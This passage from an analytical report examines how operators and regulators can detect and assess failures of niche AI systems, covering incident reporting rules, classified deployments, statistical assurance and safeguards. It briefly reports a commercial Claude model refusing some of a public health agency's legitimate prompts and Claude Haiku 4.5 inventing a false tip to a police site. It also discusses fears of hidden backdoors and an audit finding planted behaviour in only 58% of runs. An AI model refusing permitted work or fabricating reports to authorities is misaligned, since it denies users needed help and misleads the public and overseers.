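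The sites can learn even more by checking every output. Together, the 20 sites would produce their first severe failure after about five weeks on average, compared with two years for a single site. If reviewers who could recognise every failure found none in a year, the rule of three would put the upper limit at one failure in about 67,000 uses, compared with one in 3,300 for a single site. At the true rate of one in 20,000, a year without a severe failure at any of the 20 sites would be extremely unlikely.

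Mild failures would provide much more data. A Good–Turing estimate could need about 2,600 reports to be accurate to within ten percentage points. At 60 reports a year, one site would take 43 years to collect that many, and 20 such sites would take just over two.

All of this assumes that the sites use the same version of the model for similar work. Suppose a faulty database connection at one office makes the model fail severely there once in 1,000 uses, and that it never fails severely anywhere else. The total is still ten severe failures a year, so the pooled rate is still one in 20,000. That rate understates the risk at the affected office by a factor of 20 and overstates it at the other 19.

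Reports can help show whether a fault is local or widespread if they include the location. If a fault were equally common across 20 offices, the second report would have a one in 20 chance of coming from the same office as the first, so two reports from one office would suggest a local cause. Nobody could detect this pattern in a database like MAUDE, where none of the 943 reports gave a location.

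The pool also needs a count of how often each site uses the model, including sites with nothing to report. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose tracking harm and near misses relative to exposure for this reason. If sites send only reports, an office where the model works well looks the same as one where nobody uses it or nobody reports failures.

Even pooled reports can be too few to compare versions of a model. Suppose an old and a new version each had 100,000 uses, and users filed one report about the old version and four about the new one. If the two were equally safe, at least four of the five reports would still be about the new version 19% of the time. The sites should investigate the four cases, but the count alone is not a good reason to go back to the old version.

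Some systems exist at only one site. Their operators could still exchange reports with others who use the same underlying model, though differences in instructions and databases would make some reports irrelevant. Secrecy can prevent even this exchange, especially on military networks.

### Who has to report

US rules require manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Reporting is optional for individual clinicians and patients, as Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) note in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases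 of artificial intelligence*. The manufacturer must therefore report a dangerous near miss, but the hospital staff who saw it have no duty to tell the manufacturer.

In Europe, the EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the AI and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest it may do so depends on what happened:

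| Incident | Time limit after learning of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists early detection of risks as one aim. But an event counts as a serious incident only if it leads to harm or another listed consequence, so the duty does not cover near misses. The US rule on malfunctions is broader in this respect.

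Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has little practical force yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Union amended the Act in July to postpone the rules that define them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the start dates for the reporting duty on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The duty will begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as managing critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the high-risk rules start on those dates.

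Even then, many niche systems will remain outside the duty. A system already in use when the rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under Article 73, medical device providers will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because European device law has its own rules for injuries. Industrial machinery will get separate requirements, which the Commission must base partly on Article 73. The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, so the advisory model on a military network would be exempt.

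An organisation that uses a high-risk system will have to tell the provider about a serious incident. If it can't reach the provider, it will have to report the incident itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. This could matter to a small plant whose supplier has gone out of business.

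### Where reports get lost

Reports that reach a regulator can still be hard to combine. Ong and colleagues examined medical device databases from 20 regulators worldwide and found that most did not label AI devices. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were usually in separate databases, and the same product could have different names in different countries. They tried to sort reports automatically with language-processing software, but it wasn't accurate enough.

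Regulators also need people who can investigate. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. Former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled since then.

Outside medicine, many operators have no regulator that collects incident reports. Rao and colleagues found that AI incident databases each use their own criteria and that the term "AI incident" has no clear definition. Participants in NIST's workshops did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw. Some were also unsure what to do once someone had found an anomaly.

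One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This is a particular problem for niche systems. Journalists rarely hear about a wrong answer in an office of 40 people, so a public database that relies on the news will probably never include it. The 20 offices in the example could pool their incident reports without waiting for a national scheme. They would need a shared definition of a severe failure, one report form, a monthly count of uses from each office, and someone outside the 20 offices to receive the reports.

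## When the developer cannot see the system in use

The 20 offices could collect all their reports in one place and still have nobody who can explain the failures. On an isolated network, the operator's staff see the system fail but may not be able to find out why. The developer's engineers have the tools to find the cause but don't see the questions or the answers.

The operator can do part of the work alone. Suppose the advisory model ignores one of two contradictory reports and makes a confident recommendation. Staff can repeat the question ten times to see how often this happens. They can also paste both reports into the question to check whether the search software had failed to supply one. If the model still ignores one, the fault is probably in the model. Staff can then warn users about contradictory sources, but they can do little else because they usually don't know how the developer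 trained the model and can't retrain it.

The discovery chain has one more step for the developer, because someone must pass the report on. With the usual reporting habits, users in the 20 offices file one report of a severe failure every two years. If one in five of those reports reaches the developer, it hears of a severe failure about once a decade, and by then about 100 have occurred.

### What Anthropic could see

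The most detailed public account of such a split comes from a lawsuit. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted on being allowed to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

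Anthropic states in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, that once Claude was running on a classified network, the company could not reach the model, see what the Department did with it, alter it, or shut it down. Anthropic engineers with security clearances could work on a deployed model only with the Department's permission and under its supervision.

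Anthropic had an interest in saying this, because the Department had accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. But the government did not rebut the company's evidence in the parallel California case. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

The order also describes a monitor in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. It records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Even someone who could see them might miss the advisory model's severe failures, because an innocent question can receive a dangerous answer.

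Apart from the dispute over permitted uses, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. The model may have worked very well, users may not have noticed its failures, or nobody may have told the company about them. No one can tell from the feedback which explanation is right without knowing how often users report the failures they see.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic did find out about this problem, and it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. A refusal is about the easiest failure to report, because the user notices it at once and still needs an answer.

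The arrangement has one advantage for diagnosis, which is that a deployed Claude model doesn't change until Anthropic replaces it entirely. If the company keeps an identical copy and somebody describes a failure to its engineers, they can try to reproduce it months after it happened.

### The government's worry

The Department feared that the developer had too much influence. In a March memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. By August, according to the California order, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

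That left the question of what Anthropic might do before delivery, while it still controls the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas at the appeals hearing in May. He thought it mattered little whether the court considered the current model or the one the Department would need three months later, because AI would be "totally different" by then.

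The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the Department's tests could reveal a flaw that a developer had hidden on purpose. The California judge noted that the government's record didn't explain why its own testing would be insufficient. The AuditBench experiments give the government some support, because an auditing agent with its best tool found the planted behaviour in only 58% of runs. But this is a reason to worry about every supplier, and it isn't evidence of whether Anthropic would sabotage a model. Judge Karen Henderson, who sat with Katsas, saw no evidence of malice and called the Department's action "a spectacular overreach".

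A developer could receive a written account of every failure without having any control over the running system. But the Department also objected when Anthropic asked how its model was used. In his memo, Michael held it against the company that its leadership had "questioned" the use of Claude in an operation. The California judge found nothing in the record to show whether the concern was about ethics or about Claude's ability to do the job, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the Department that the company had no objection. Suppliers have a good reason not to ask how their models are used if asking can make them look hostile.

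The courts have so far split. On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. Katsas's majority opinion held that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems.

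Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Neither lawsuit is about who should tell a developer when its model fails.

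### Eight more suppliers

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle on its secret and top secret networks. *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear whether all eight already had full authorisation, and the Pentagon did not answer questions from DefenseScoop, which published the article. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* said the Pentagon had not made clear how it would use the tools or when they would arrive.

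The best public description of testing on these networks is still about Claude. According to the California order, cloud companies and the Department test each new model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback and requests. The Department may test the newer suppliers' models in the same way. It has also asked industry for a standard set of testing tools.

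Much less is public about what happens after approval. Claude Gov's risk scores show that some logging takes place, but there appears to be no public account of who reads the logs, how long the Department keeps them or where an analyst should report a wrong answer. The Department may have good procedures that it keeps secret, but a developer without access to them knows little more about them than the public does.

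Having models from several suppliers could help users notice failures. A user who puts the same question to two models can investigate when they disagree, although both may make the same mistake. Lauren Kahn, an analyst and former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that people who can compare models' answers start to appreciate that the systems work differently. She also wants the Pentagon to train users against automation bias.

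The drawback is that evidence about each model accumulates more slowly if users divide their questions among several. If the advisory model's 10,000 annual uses were split evenly between four models, a year without a severe failure would put the upper limit on each model's severe failure rate at about one in 830 uses, compared with one in 3,300 if a single model handled them all.

### Who checks the military's systems

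Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers of weapons would judge whether the weapons worked. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

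The armed services still have their own testers, but those testers work for the organisations that will use the systems. The office also concentrates on major weapons programmes, so even before the cuts it might never have examined an advisory model for 40 analysts. The cuts probably matter more for AI that the military builds into weapons.

In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its department-wide testing of major weapons. They also doubt that it has the data to monitor AI performance, since many of the systems are proprietary. If they are right, the operator may be unable to diagnose a failure even when it has every question and answer. The military's lists of its AI systems are secret, so outsiders can't count the deployments affected. By one estimate, more than 800 AI projects had unclassified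 funding in 2023.

The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the Department's own inspector general can both examine classified programmes, but their powers are limited. The Accountability Office can't go to court for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's audit that would need sensitive operational or intelligence information, but must then tell Congress why. Both auditors also tend to examine how an agency manages a programme, so they could find out whether an office keeps logs and investigates reports, but are less likely to find a particular kind of wrong answer.

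European law leaves a similar gap, because the EU AI Act exempts purely military and national security systems, whoever supplies them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is better suited to regulating military AI. If a company sells the same model to an army and to a civilian operator, the civilian use can still fall under the Act. A serious incident in civilian use might then have to be reported under the civilian rules described earlier, but those rules would not require a report of the same failure in a military command centre.

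### Isolated plants

A waterworks or chemical plant can have the same split. Its control room staff see a bad recommendation or a strange valve setting, while the supplier knows how the model works. But the barrier at a plant is usually there mainly to keep out harmful commands, rather than to protect secrets as on a military network.

Many industrial plants use a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Sensor readings and error logs can leave the plant, but nothing can come back through the same link. On secret networks, operators often install diodes the other way round, so that updates can enter but information can't leave. The supplier of a plant's AI may therefore see a failure the same day but wait months to install a fix. The supplier of a military model may deliver a new version without knowing what was wrong with the old one.

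The principles that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published in December 2025 favour this outward flow, in which the control network sends data to an AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. They also advise against relying on language models for safety decisions. Some suppliers still need to connect remotely, and US power grid rules require operators of the more important control systems to be able to detect such sessions and cut them off. A plant can use the same safeguards when it asks an AI supplier to investigate a failure.

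Failures at plants with secrets to protect can stay unexplained for much longer. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, malware called Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the control room's screens showed normal readings. In early 2010 international inspectors noticed that workers were replacing an unusual number of centrifuges, but had no right to ask why. A security company in Belarus found the malware on a customer's computer that June, and researchers spent months working out what it did. Stuxnet was sabotage and involved no AI, but it shows that people can see a failure every day, with inspectors on site, and still not know the cause.

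### Getting failures across the barrier

An operator can tell the developer about a failure in several ways without opening the network to them. The table shows how four of these ways apply to the advisory model's trouble with contradictory reports.

| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared developer staff on site | One or two engineers see the real question, reports and answer | The help of colleagues who have no clearance |
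| Declassified description | The model sometimes ignores a contradiction between its sources | The exact wording and documents |
| Rebuilt test case | An invented question and two invented reports that cause the same failure | Any real detail that nobody realised was important |
| Inspector with access | Only what the inspector may pass on | Most of the technical detail, and often any public account |

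Engineers with security clearances can learn the most about a single failure, because they can change the question slightly and see how the answer changes. But the tools and computing power they normally use may not be available on site. They also work for the supplier, which may prefer to blame the operator's database, and the operator may distrust them for the same reason the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic. A small office is unlikely to get its own engineer, so one engineer would probably have to visit many sites.

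Everyone at the developer can read a declassified description. The list of warning signs that nuclear specialists gave Anthropic worked in a similar way, but the specialists already understood the dangerous requests it covered. When a failure is unexplained, the person who removes the secrets may also remove the details that would reveal its cause. For example, if the advisory model ignores reports that write dates in a certain format, a description that mentions only "contradictory sources" will lead the developer's engineers to investigate the wrong problem.

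A rebuilt test case solves much of this problem, because the operator can check it before sending it to the developer. Staff replace the real places, names and events with invented ones and run the new version repeatedly on their own copy of the model. If it never fails, they have removed a detail that matters to the failure and should put details back one at a time, as far as secrecy allows. Once it fails about as often as the original, a security officer can review it for release.

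The developer then runs the test case on an identical copy of the system. If the test case fails in a tenth of attempts, 30 runs have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If all 30 succeed, the cause is probably something else in the operator's setup, such as its instructions or search software. The method's weakness is that an analyst has to invent realistic documents, which people will probably do only for failures they already consider serious. The developer will therefore hear little about the mild failures that might have given an earlier warning.

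An inspector is more useful for checking whether the other arrangements work than for finding failures directly. An inspector who spent a week at an office reading 500 randomly chosen answers, at five minutes each, would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one of the advisory model's severe failures. The inspector would do better to start with users' complaints and trace who received each one, whether anyone reproduced the failure and whether the developer heard about it. An inspector who belongs to neither organisation can also report that one is ignoring the other, but the public may never see that report, and the inspector may have no power to make anyone act on it.

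A small operator could combine these methods by rebuilding its serious failures as test cases, sending short descriptions of the rest, and asking for a cleared engineer only when the developer can't reproduce a failure. Someone at the developer would still need to read what the operator sends.

### When the developer had full access

A failure can go unnoticed for a long time even when the developer can see the system in use. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic was running the model itself and had records of what it did, but took about two months to detect the tip and tell the police. According to Fortune, the police called the delay unacceptable.

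The message was on the police site, but the police had no indication that an AI had invented it. Anthropic had a record of the model doing so that nobody there had picked out. The company needed a faster way to find the few harmful actions among a great many harmless ones, and better access would not have helped with that. The case is mild, because the tip did no known damage and Anthropic eventually disclosed it.

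In two months, the advisory model would answer about 1,700 more questions. An operator can measure its own delay by holding a drill. Someone files a report of an invented failure, with a mark that only the organisers recognise, and records when the report reaches each person in the chain. If the developer has agreed to take part, the drill ends when one of its engineers tries to reproduce the failure. If the report is still waiting for a security review after two months, the operator knows which step to fix first.

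## What level of assurance each kind of evidence supports

Someone has to decide from the tests, trials and reports whether the system is safe enough to use. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for reactors and chemical plants have a scale for this in IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics. Its four safety integrity levels limit how often a safety function may fail on demand, meaning when it has to act.

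| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Clean demands needed, rule of three | Clean demands needed, Annex D | Limit for functions in frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 300 | 1 failure in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 1 in a million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |

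All the counts are for 95% confidence. The rule of three gives the minimum count needed to place a system in each range. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints the stricter counts from Annex D to part 7 of the standard, which are enough to show the best rate in each range.

With 10,000 clean uses, the advisory model has enough evidence for level 3 by the rule of three and for level 2 by Annex D. Its true rate, one severe failure in 20,000 uses, would fall within level 4. These levels are much too high, because the per-demand scale applies only to functions that act at most once a year. For functions that act more often, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. The advisory model fails severely about once in 17,500 hours, almost six times the maximum rate for level 1, the lowest level. To show level 1 on the hourly scale, it would have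 to run without a severe failure for 34 years by the rule of three, or ten times as long by Annex D.

Even a good count wouldn't be enough to claim a safety integrity level. IEC (2022), the commission that publishes the standard, explains that safety integrity covers systematic faults, such as software errors, as well as random hardware breakdowns. Developers must therefore also follow set methods of design and checking and build in a minimum of redundancy. The levels also apply only to safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state, so they don't apply to a model that only gives advice. Annex D is guidance rather than a requirement, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calls its information sparse and sometimes misleading.

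Daniels and Tudor reject such counts for most software, because a program's chance of success can change from one run to the next. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so it would work 65,535 times and then be certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours before its first failure.

Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these examples break the conditions the statistical model requires. He is right about the mathematics, but an operator can't tell from a record without failures whether the conditions hold. Pooling records doesn't solve this. Twenty offices could each run the leap-year program for 12 months without a failure, and then all see it fail on the same day.

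### The four methods compared

The table shows the most that each method could establish about the advisory model. The upper limits are 95% confidence limits for the case where a method finds no failures.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Strongest number for the advisory model | What would void the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The model can fail in a particular way | 20 failures in 200 prompts with contradictory sources, which implies one in 20,000 uses | Contradictions are more common in real use than the logs suggest, or the model also fails in other ways |
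| Simulation | Severe failures are rare on questions like last year's | At most one in 3,300, from replaying 10,000 questions | The test setup differs from the real one, or users start asking new kinds of question |
| Silent trial | Severe failures are rare on live opening questions | At most one in 830, from 2,500 questions in three months | Nobody knows the right answers, or users ask different questions once they see the outputs |
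| Field reports | Failures that users notice and report are rare | At most one in 170, from a year without reports | Users notice and report fewer than the assumed one in 20 |

Only red-teaming gives an estimate close to the true failure rate, and only because an analyst guessed correctly where the fault was. If the analyst had guessed wrong and found nothing, red-teaming would have given no estimate. The other methods don't depend on a guess, but they need far more cases than one office can supply. Even if the replayed questions, the silent trial and a further year of fully checked use all showed no failures, and each case counted as an independent test, the 22,500 cases would only support an upper limit of one in 7,500 on the failure rate. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification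 is relatively modest.

Field reports improve most with scale, although they look like the weakest evidence. If 20 offices report no severe failures for a year, that supports an upper limit of one severe failure in 3,300 answers, the same limit one office gets by checking every answer for a year and finding none. Field reports take almost no effort to collect, but this limit depends entirely on the guess that users report one severe failure in 20.

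### Adding prior confidence

A clean record justifies more confidence when the assessor already has good reason to trust the system. An ordinary Bayesian calculation can account for this, but the assessor has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend all of those numbers. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao applied to linked failures, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then uses the complete set of starting beliefs that fits those and gives the worst result.

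Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, give a version that needs a single belief. The assessor has confidence θ that the system has no fault that could cause a severe failure. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could belong to any failure rate. If it all belongs to one rate, q, then after n clean uses the chance that the next use fails is

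(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)^n / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^n]

A high q makes this number small, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed by now. A very low q also makes it small, because the next use would almost certainly go well. The worst case is near q = 1/(n + 1), and it leads to a simple upper limit:

chance that the next use fails ≤ (1 − θ)/θ × 1/(n + 1) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))^n

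For large n, the last factor is about 0.37. With 90% confidence and 10,000 clean uses, the limit is

0.111 × 0.0001 × 0.37 = 0.000004, or about 4 in a million.

Using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion would put the chance at one in 10,000, so the 90% confidence improves the result by a factor of about 25. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst starting beliefs depend on the question. For the chance of any severe failure in the next 10,000 uses, the worst q is about one in 14,000 and the limit is 2.6%, compared with 50% for the observer with no prior opinion.

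Both results depend heavily on the assessor's 90% confidence. At 50% confidence, the limit for the next use would be nine times as high. The method uses conservative assumptions for anything the assessor doesn't specify, but it takes the stated belief as given.

In the running example that belief is wrong, because the model does have a severe fault. The calculated limit falls below the model's true failure rate after about 820 uses without a severe failure, which is one month's work. The model has a 96% chance of reaching that point. After a year without a severe failure, the true rate is 12 times the limit.

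Zhao and colleagues' example has the same weakness. They simulated an underwater robot that turns valves and sometimes enters muddy water, where each step has a one in 100,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. The assessor was 90% confident that the chance was zero. After 49 missions, the method's estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, still safely above the real risk. But about 4,100 steps in muddy water without a catastrophe would have pushed the estimate below the real risk.

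A severe failure would expose the mistaken belief, but Salako and Muhammad show that after one failure, the guaranteed chance of future success drops to zero, however many uses went well. This happens because the failure proves that the system has a fault, and the assessor never said how bad a faulty system could be. To keep the guarantee above zero, the assessor has to defend at least two more beliefs, such as how likely a faulty version is to fail less than once in a million uses and how likely it is to fail less than once in 10,000. One extra belief isn't enough, because in the worst case the low failure rates would be so close to zero that the failure would rule them out too.

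This caution increases the evidence needed even when nothing fails. In the earlier example, the assessor started with a complete set of beliefs, and the program needed 4,602 clean demands to support 99% confidence in the next 46. When Salako and Muhammad kept only three of the probabilities that those beliefs implied and assumed the worst about the rest, the program needed 46,861.

### Whether anyone can be 90% sure of a learned model

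Confidence that conventional software has no dangerous fault usually rests on the software's simplicity or on a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Daniels and Tudor think proof has become practical and affordable, though Tudor's company sells a proof tool. Bishop (2013) notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that few systems have such proofs, and that an error in the requirements or in the proof software can still leave a fault in those that do.

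A language model has no complete specification against which its behavior could be proved correct. The most relevant international guidance is a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report lists the missing specification among the main obstacles to checking AI, and says that statistical testing of a trained model gives a confidence interval for its error rate, not a hard upper limit. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of small networks, such as that slight changes to an image won't change the label, but they have trouble doing so for large ones.

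A developer's track record could also justify confidence, but by Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, it takes eight successful products to justify 90% confidence that the ninth will succeed. Probably no developer of language models has even one product free of severe faults.

An assessor might instead start from a weaker belief, such as 90% confidence that the model fails severely less than once in 1,000 uses. This is much easier to defend, but the clean year then adds no assurance under this method. The same belief could be held by someone who is almost certain that the rate is just below one in 1,000, and no clean record would change that person's mind. To use the clean year, the assessor would also have to say how likely the lower rates are, and for a language model there is little to base those numbers on.

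90% confidence isn't justified for the advisory model itself, but it could be for a small conventional program that limits what the model can do. Despite their objections, Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may work for an interlock (a simple program that blocks unsafe actions) if it follows fixed logical rules and keeps no memory between runs.

### How to need less assurance

An operator can often reduce the risk with less effort by restricting the model than by collecting more evidence about it. The clean year included only 100 uses in emergencies, so it can't rule out a severe failure rate of 3% in those conditions. The operator could forbid emergency use until someone has tested the model in emergencies. Since red-teaming has shown that contradictory sources cause severe failures, the operator could also add a program that detects contradictions and sends those questions, about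 five a year, to a person. If the program caught nine in ten contradictions, the severe failure rate would fall from one in 20,000 to one in 200,000, assuming the model has no other severe fault.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much safety depends on them. At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only while developing one. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for instance by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, engineers have isolated it so that it can't affect the safety function. The report also defines three classes of AI technology. Existing safety standards fully cover class I and partly cover class II. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models usually fall into class II or III. At level D the class doesn't matter, because the ordinary standards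 are enough.

The report describes several ways to put conventional technology around an AI. A monitor can switch to a simple backup controller when the AI's inputs or outputs look abnormal. A "safety cage" can keep the AI's commands within a range that engineers worked out in advance. But monitors that rely on the AI's own confidence can miss errors, because a model may be confidently wrong, and switching to the backup is useless if it is too late to reach a safe state. If the cage is too tight, there is no point in having the AI, because it can do little more than copy the limits.

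The benefit of a safeguard comes from multiplication:

accident rate = rate of AI failures × chance that the safeguard fails when the AI has failed

The reactor controller from the section on simulation overheats the reactor once in 20,000 start-ups. The plant could add a conventional shutdown that cuts the heat when the temperature gets too high. If the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands, and independently of the controller, the reactor would overheat once in 20 million start-ups. Nobody could test the controller to that standard, but testers can show that the shutdown fails no more than once in 1,000 demands by running 3,000 demands without a failure, and the testers at Sizewell B ran 5,000.

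The weakest assumption here is that the controller and the shutdown fail independently. That controller failed when both of its temperature sensors were faulty. If the shutdown reads the same two sensors, it will fail at the same times, and the accident rate will still be one in 20,000. Even if only 1% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the shutdown, the reactor overheats about once in 1.8 million start-ups, 11 times as often as the simple product suggests. The shutdown therefore needs its own sensors, power supply and wiring.

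The report's other suggestion is to have several AI models vote, but these are harder to make independent. The report recommends using different teams, training data and labelling rules for each model. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of the experiment with 27 versions of a program, which found that a majority vote among three versions was on average five to nine times as reliable as a single version. This gain is useful, but far smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

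An advisory model has no temperature limit that an automatic shutdown could enforce, so its main safeguard is usually a person. If a second analyst has to approve each recommendation and catches half of the dangerous ones, the rate falls to one in 40,000. But the most persuasive errors are the most likely to get past both analysts.

Standards bodies are expanding TR 5469 into the TS 22440 series, a fuller set of specifications. Part 1 will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that protect against AI failures, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, says the document applies to all types of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will contain worked examples. It was still a committee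 draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

In June, ISO (2026) published newer guidance for hospitals on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. It excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, which are the hardest to assess.

### Whether critical software has to be ultra-reliable

Bishop argues that testing understates how safe critical software is in practice. By his account, tests before release can support a claim of perhaps one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. If every critical system on an airliner failed that often, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. When he wrote, there were about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes.

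He gives two reasons why software with a modest failure rate can still be safe enough. Most dangerous failures don't cause an accident, because a pilot or a standby system steps in. Engineers can also remove a software fault for good once they find it, so it doesn't keep causing failures.

If each failure has a probability p_fix of leading to a successful repair, a fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before it is gone. With N dangerous faults, and a probability p_acc that a failure causes an accident, the expected number of accidents in the life of the whole fleet is at most

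N × p_acc / p_fix

The formula doesn't include the failure rate. More frequent failures lead to an earlier repair but don't increase the expected total, as long as nobody uses the software while engineers attempt a repair. In Bishop's example, an avionics system has one dangerous fault, a tenth of failures lead to a repair, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals across the fleet are then ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs that take three months, these rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over five years of sales, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion flight hours, close to the usual target of one, compared with 100 without repairs.

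Bishop acknowledges that early users may face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators don't accept this kind of argument. He suggests using the argument as a backup to a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim is wrong, there is still a 98% chance that the fault never causes an accident. He also says the benefit is greatest in large fleets.

Too few people use a niche system for user reports to protect them from its faults. Users report only one in 20 of the advisory model's severe failures, so a fault causes at least 20 failures on average before anyone fixes it. If 1,000 offices use the model, each has about a 2% chance of seeing one of those failures. If only one office uses it, that office would have to experience all 20 itself, which would take 40 years, and it will have replaced the model long before then.

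Bishop also assumes that repairs add no new faults and that someone can estimate how many dangerous faults there are. Both assumptions are hard to defend for a language model. Its developer usually repairs it by training it further, which can make previously correct answers wrong, and nobody has a good way to count its faults.

Daniels and Tudor respond differently to the gap between what tests can show and what aviation needs. They point to DO-178C, the software standard for airliners, which sets strict rules for writing and checking code rather than requiring a failure rate. They say that in nearly 30 years under this standard and its predecessor, no passenger airliner was lost because software failed to meet its requirements. The software-related accidents came from bad requirements. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the software followed its specification when it pushed the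 nose down after a sensor failed. This is good evidence for strict development rules, but a language model's developer can't follow most of them without a specification.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. TR 5469 suggests using this form, which it calls an "assurance case", to present the reasons for accepting an AI system.

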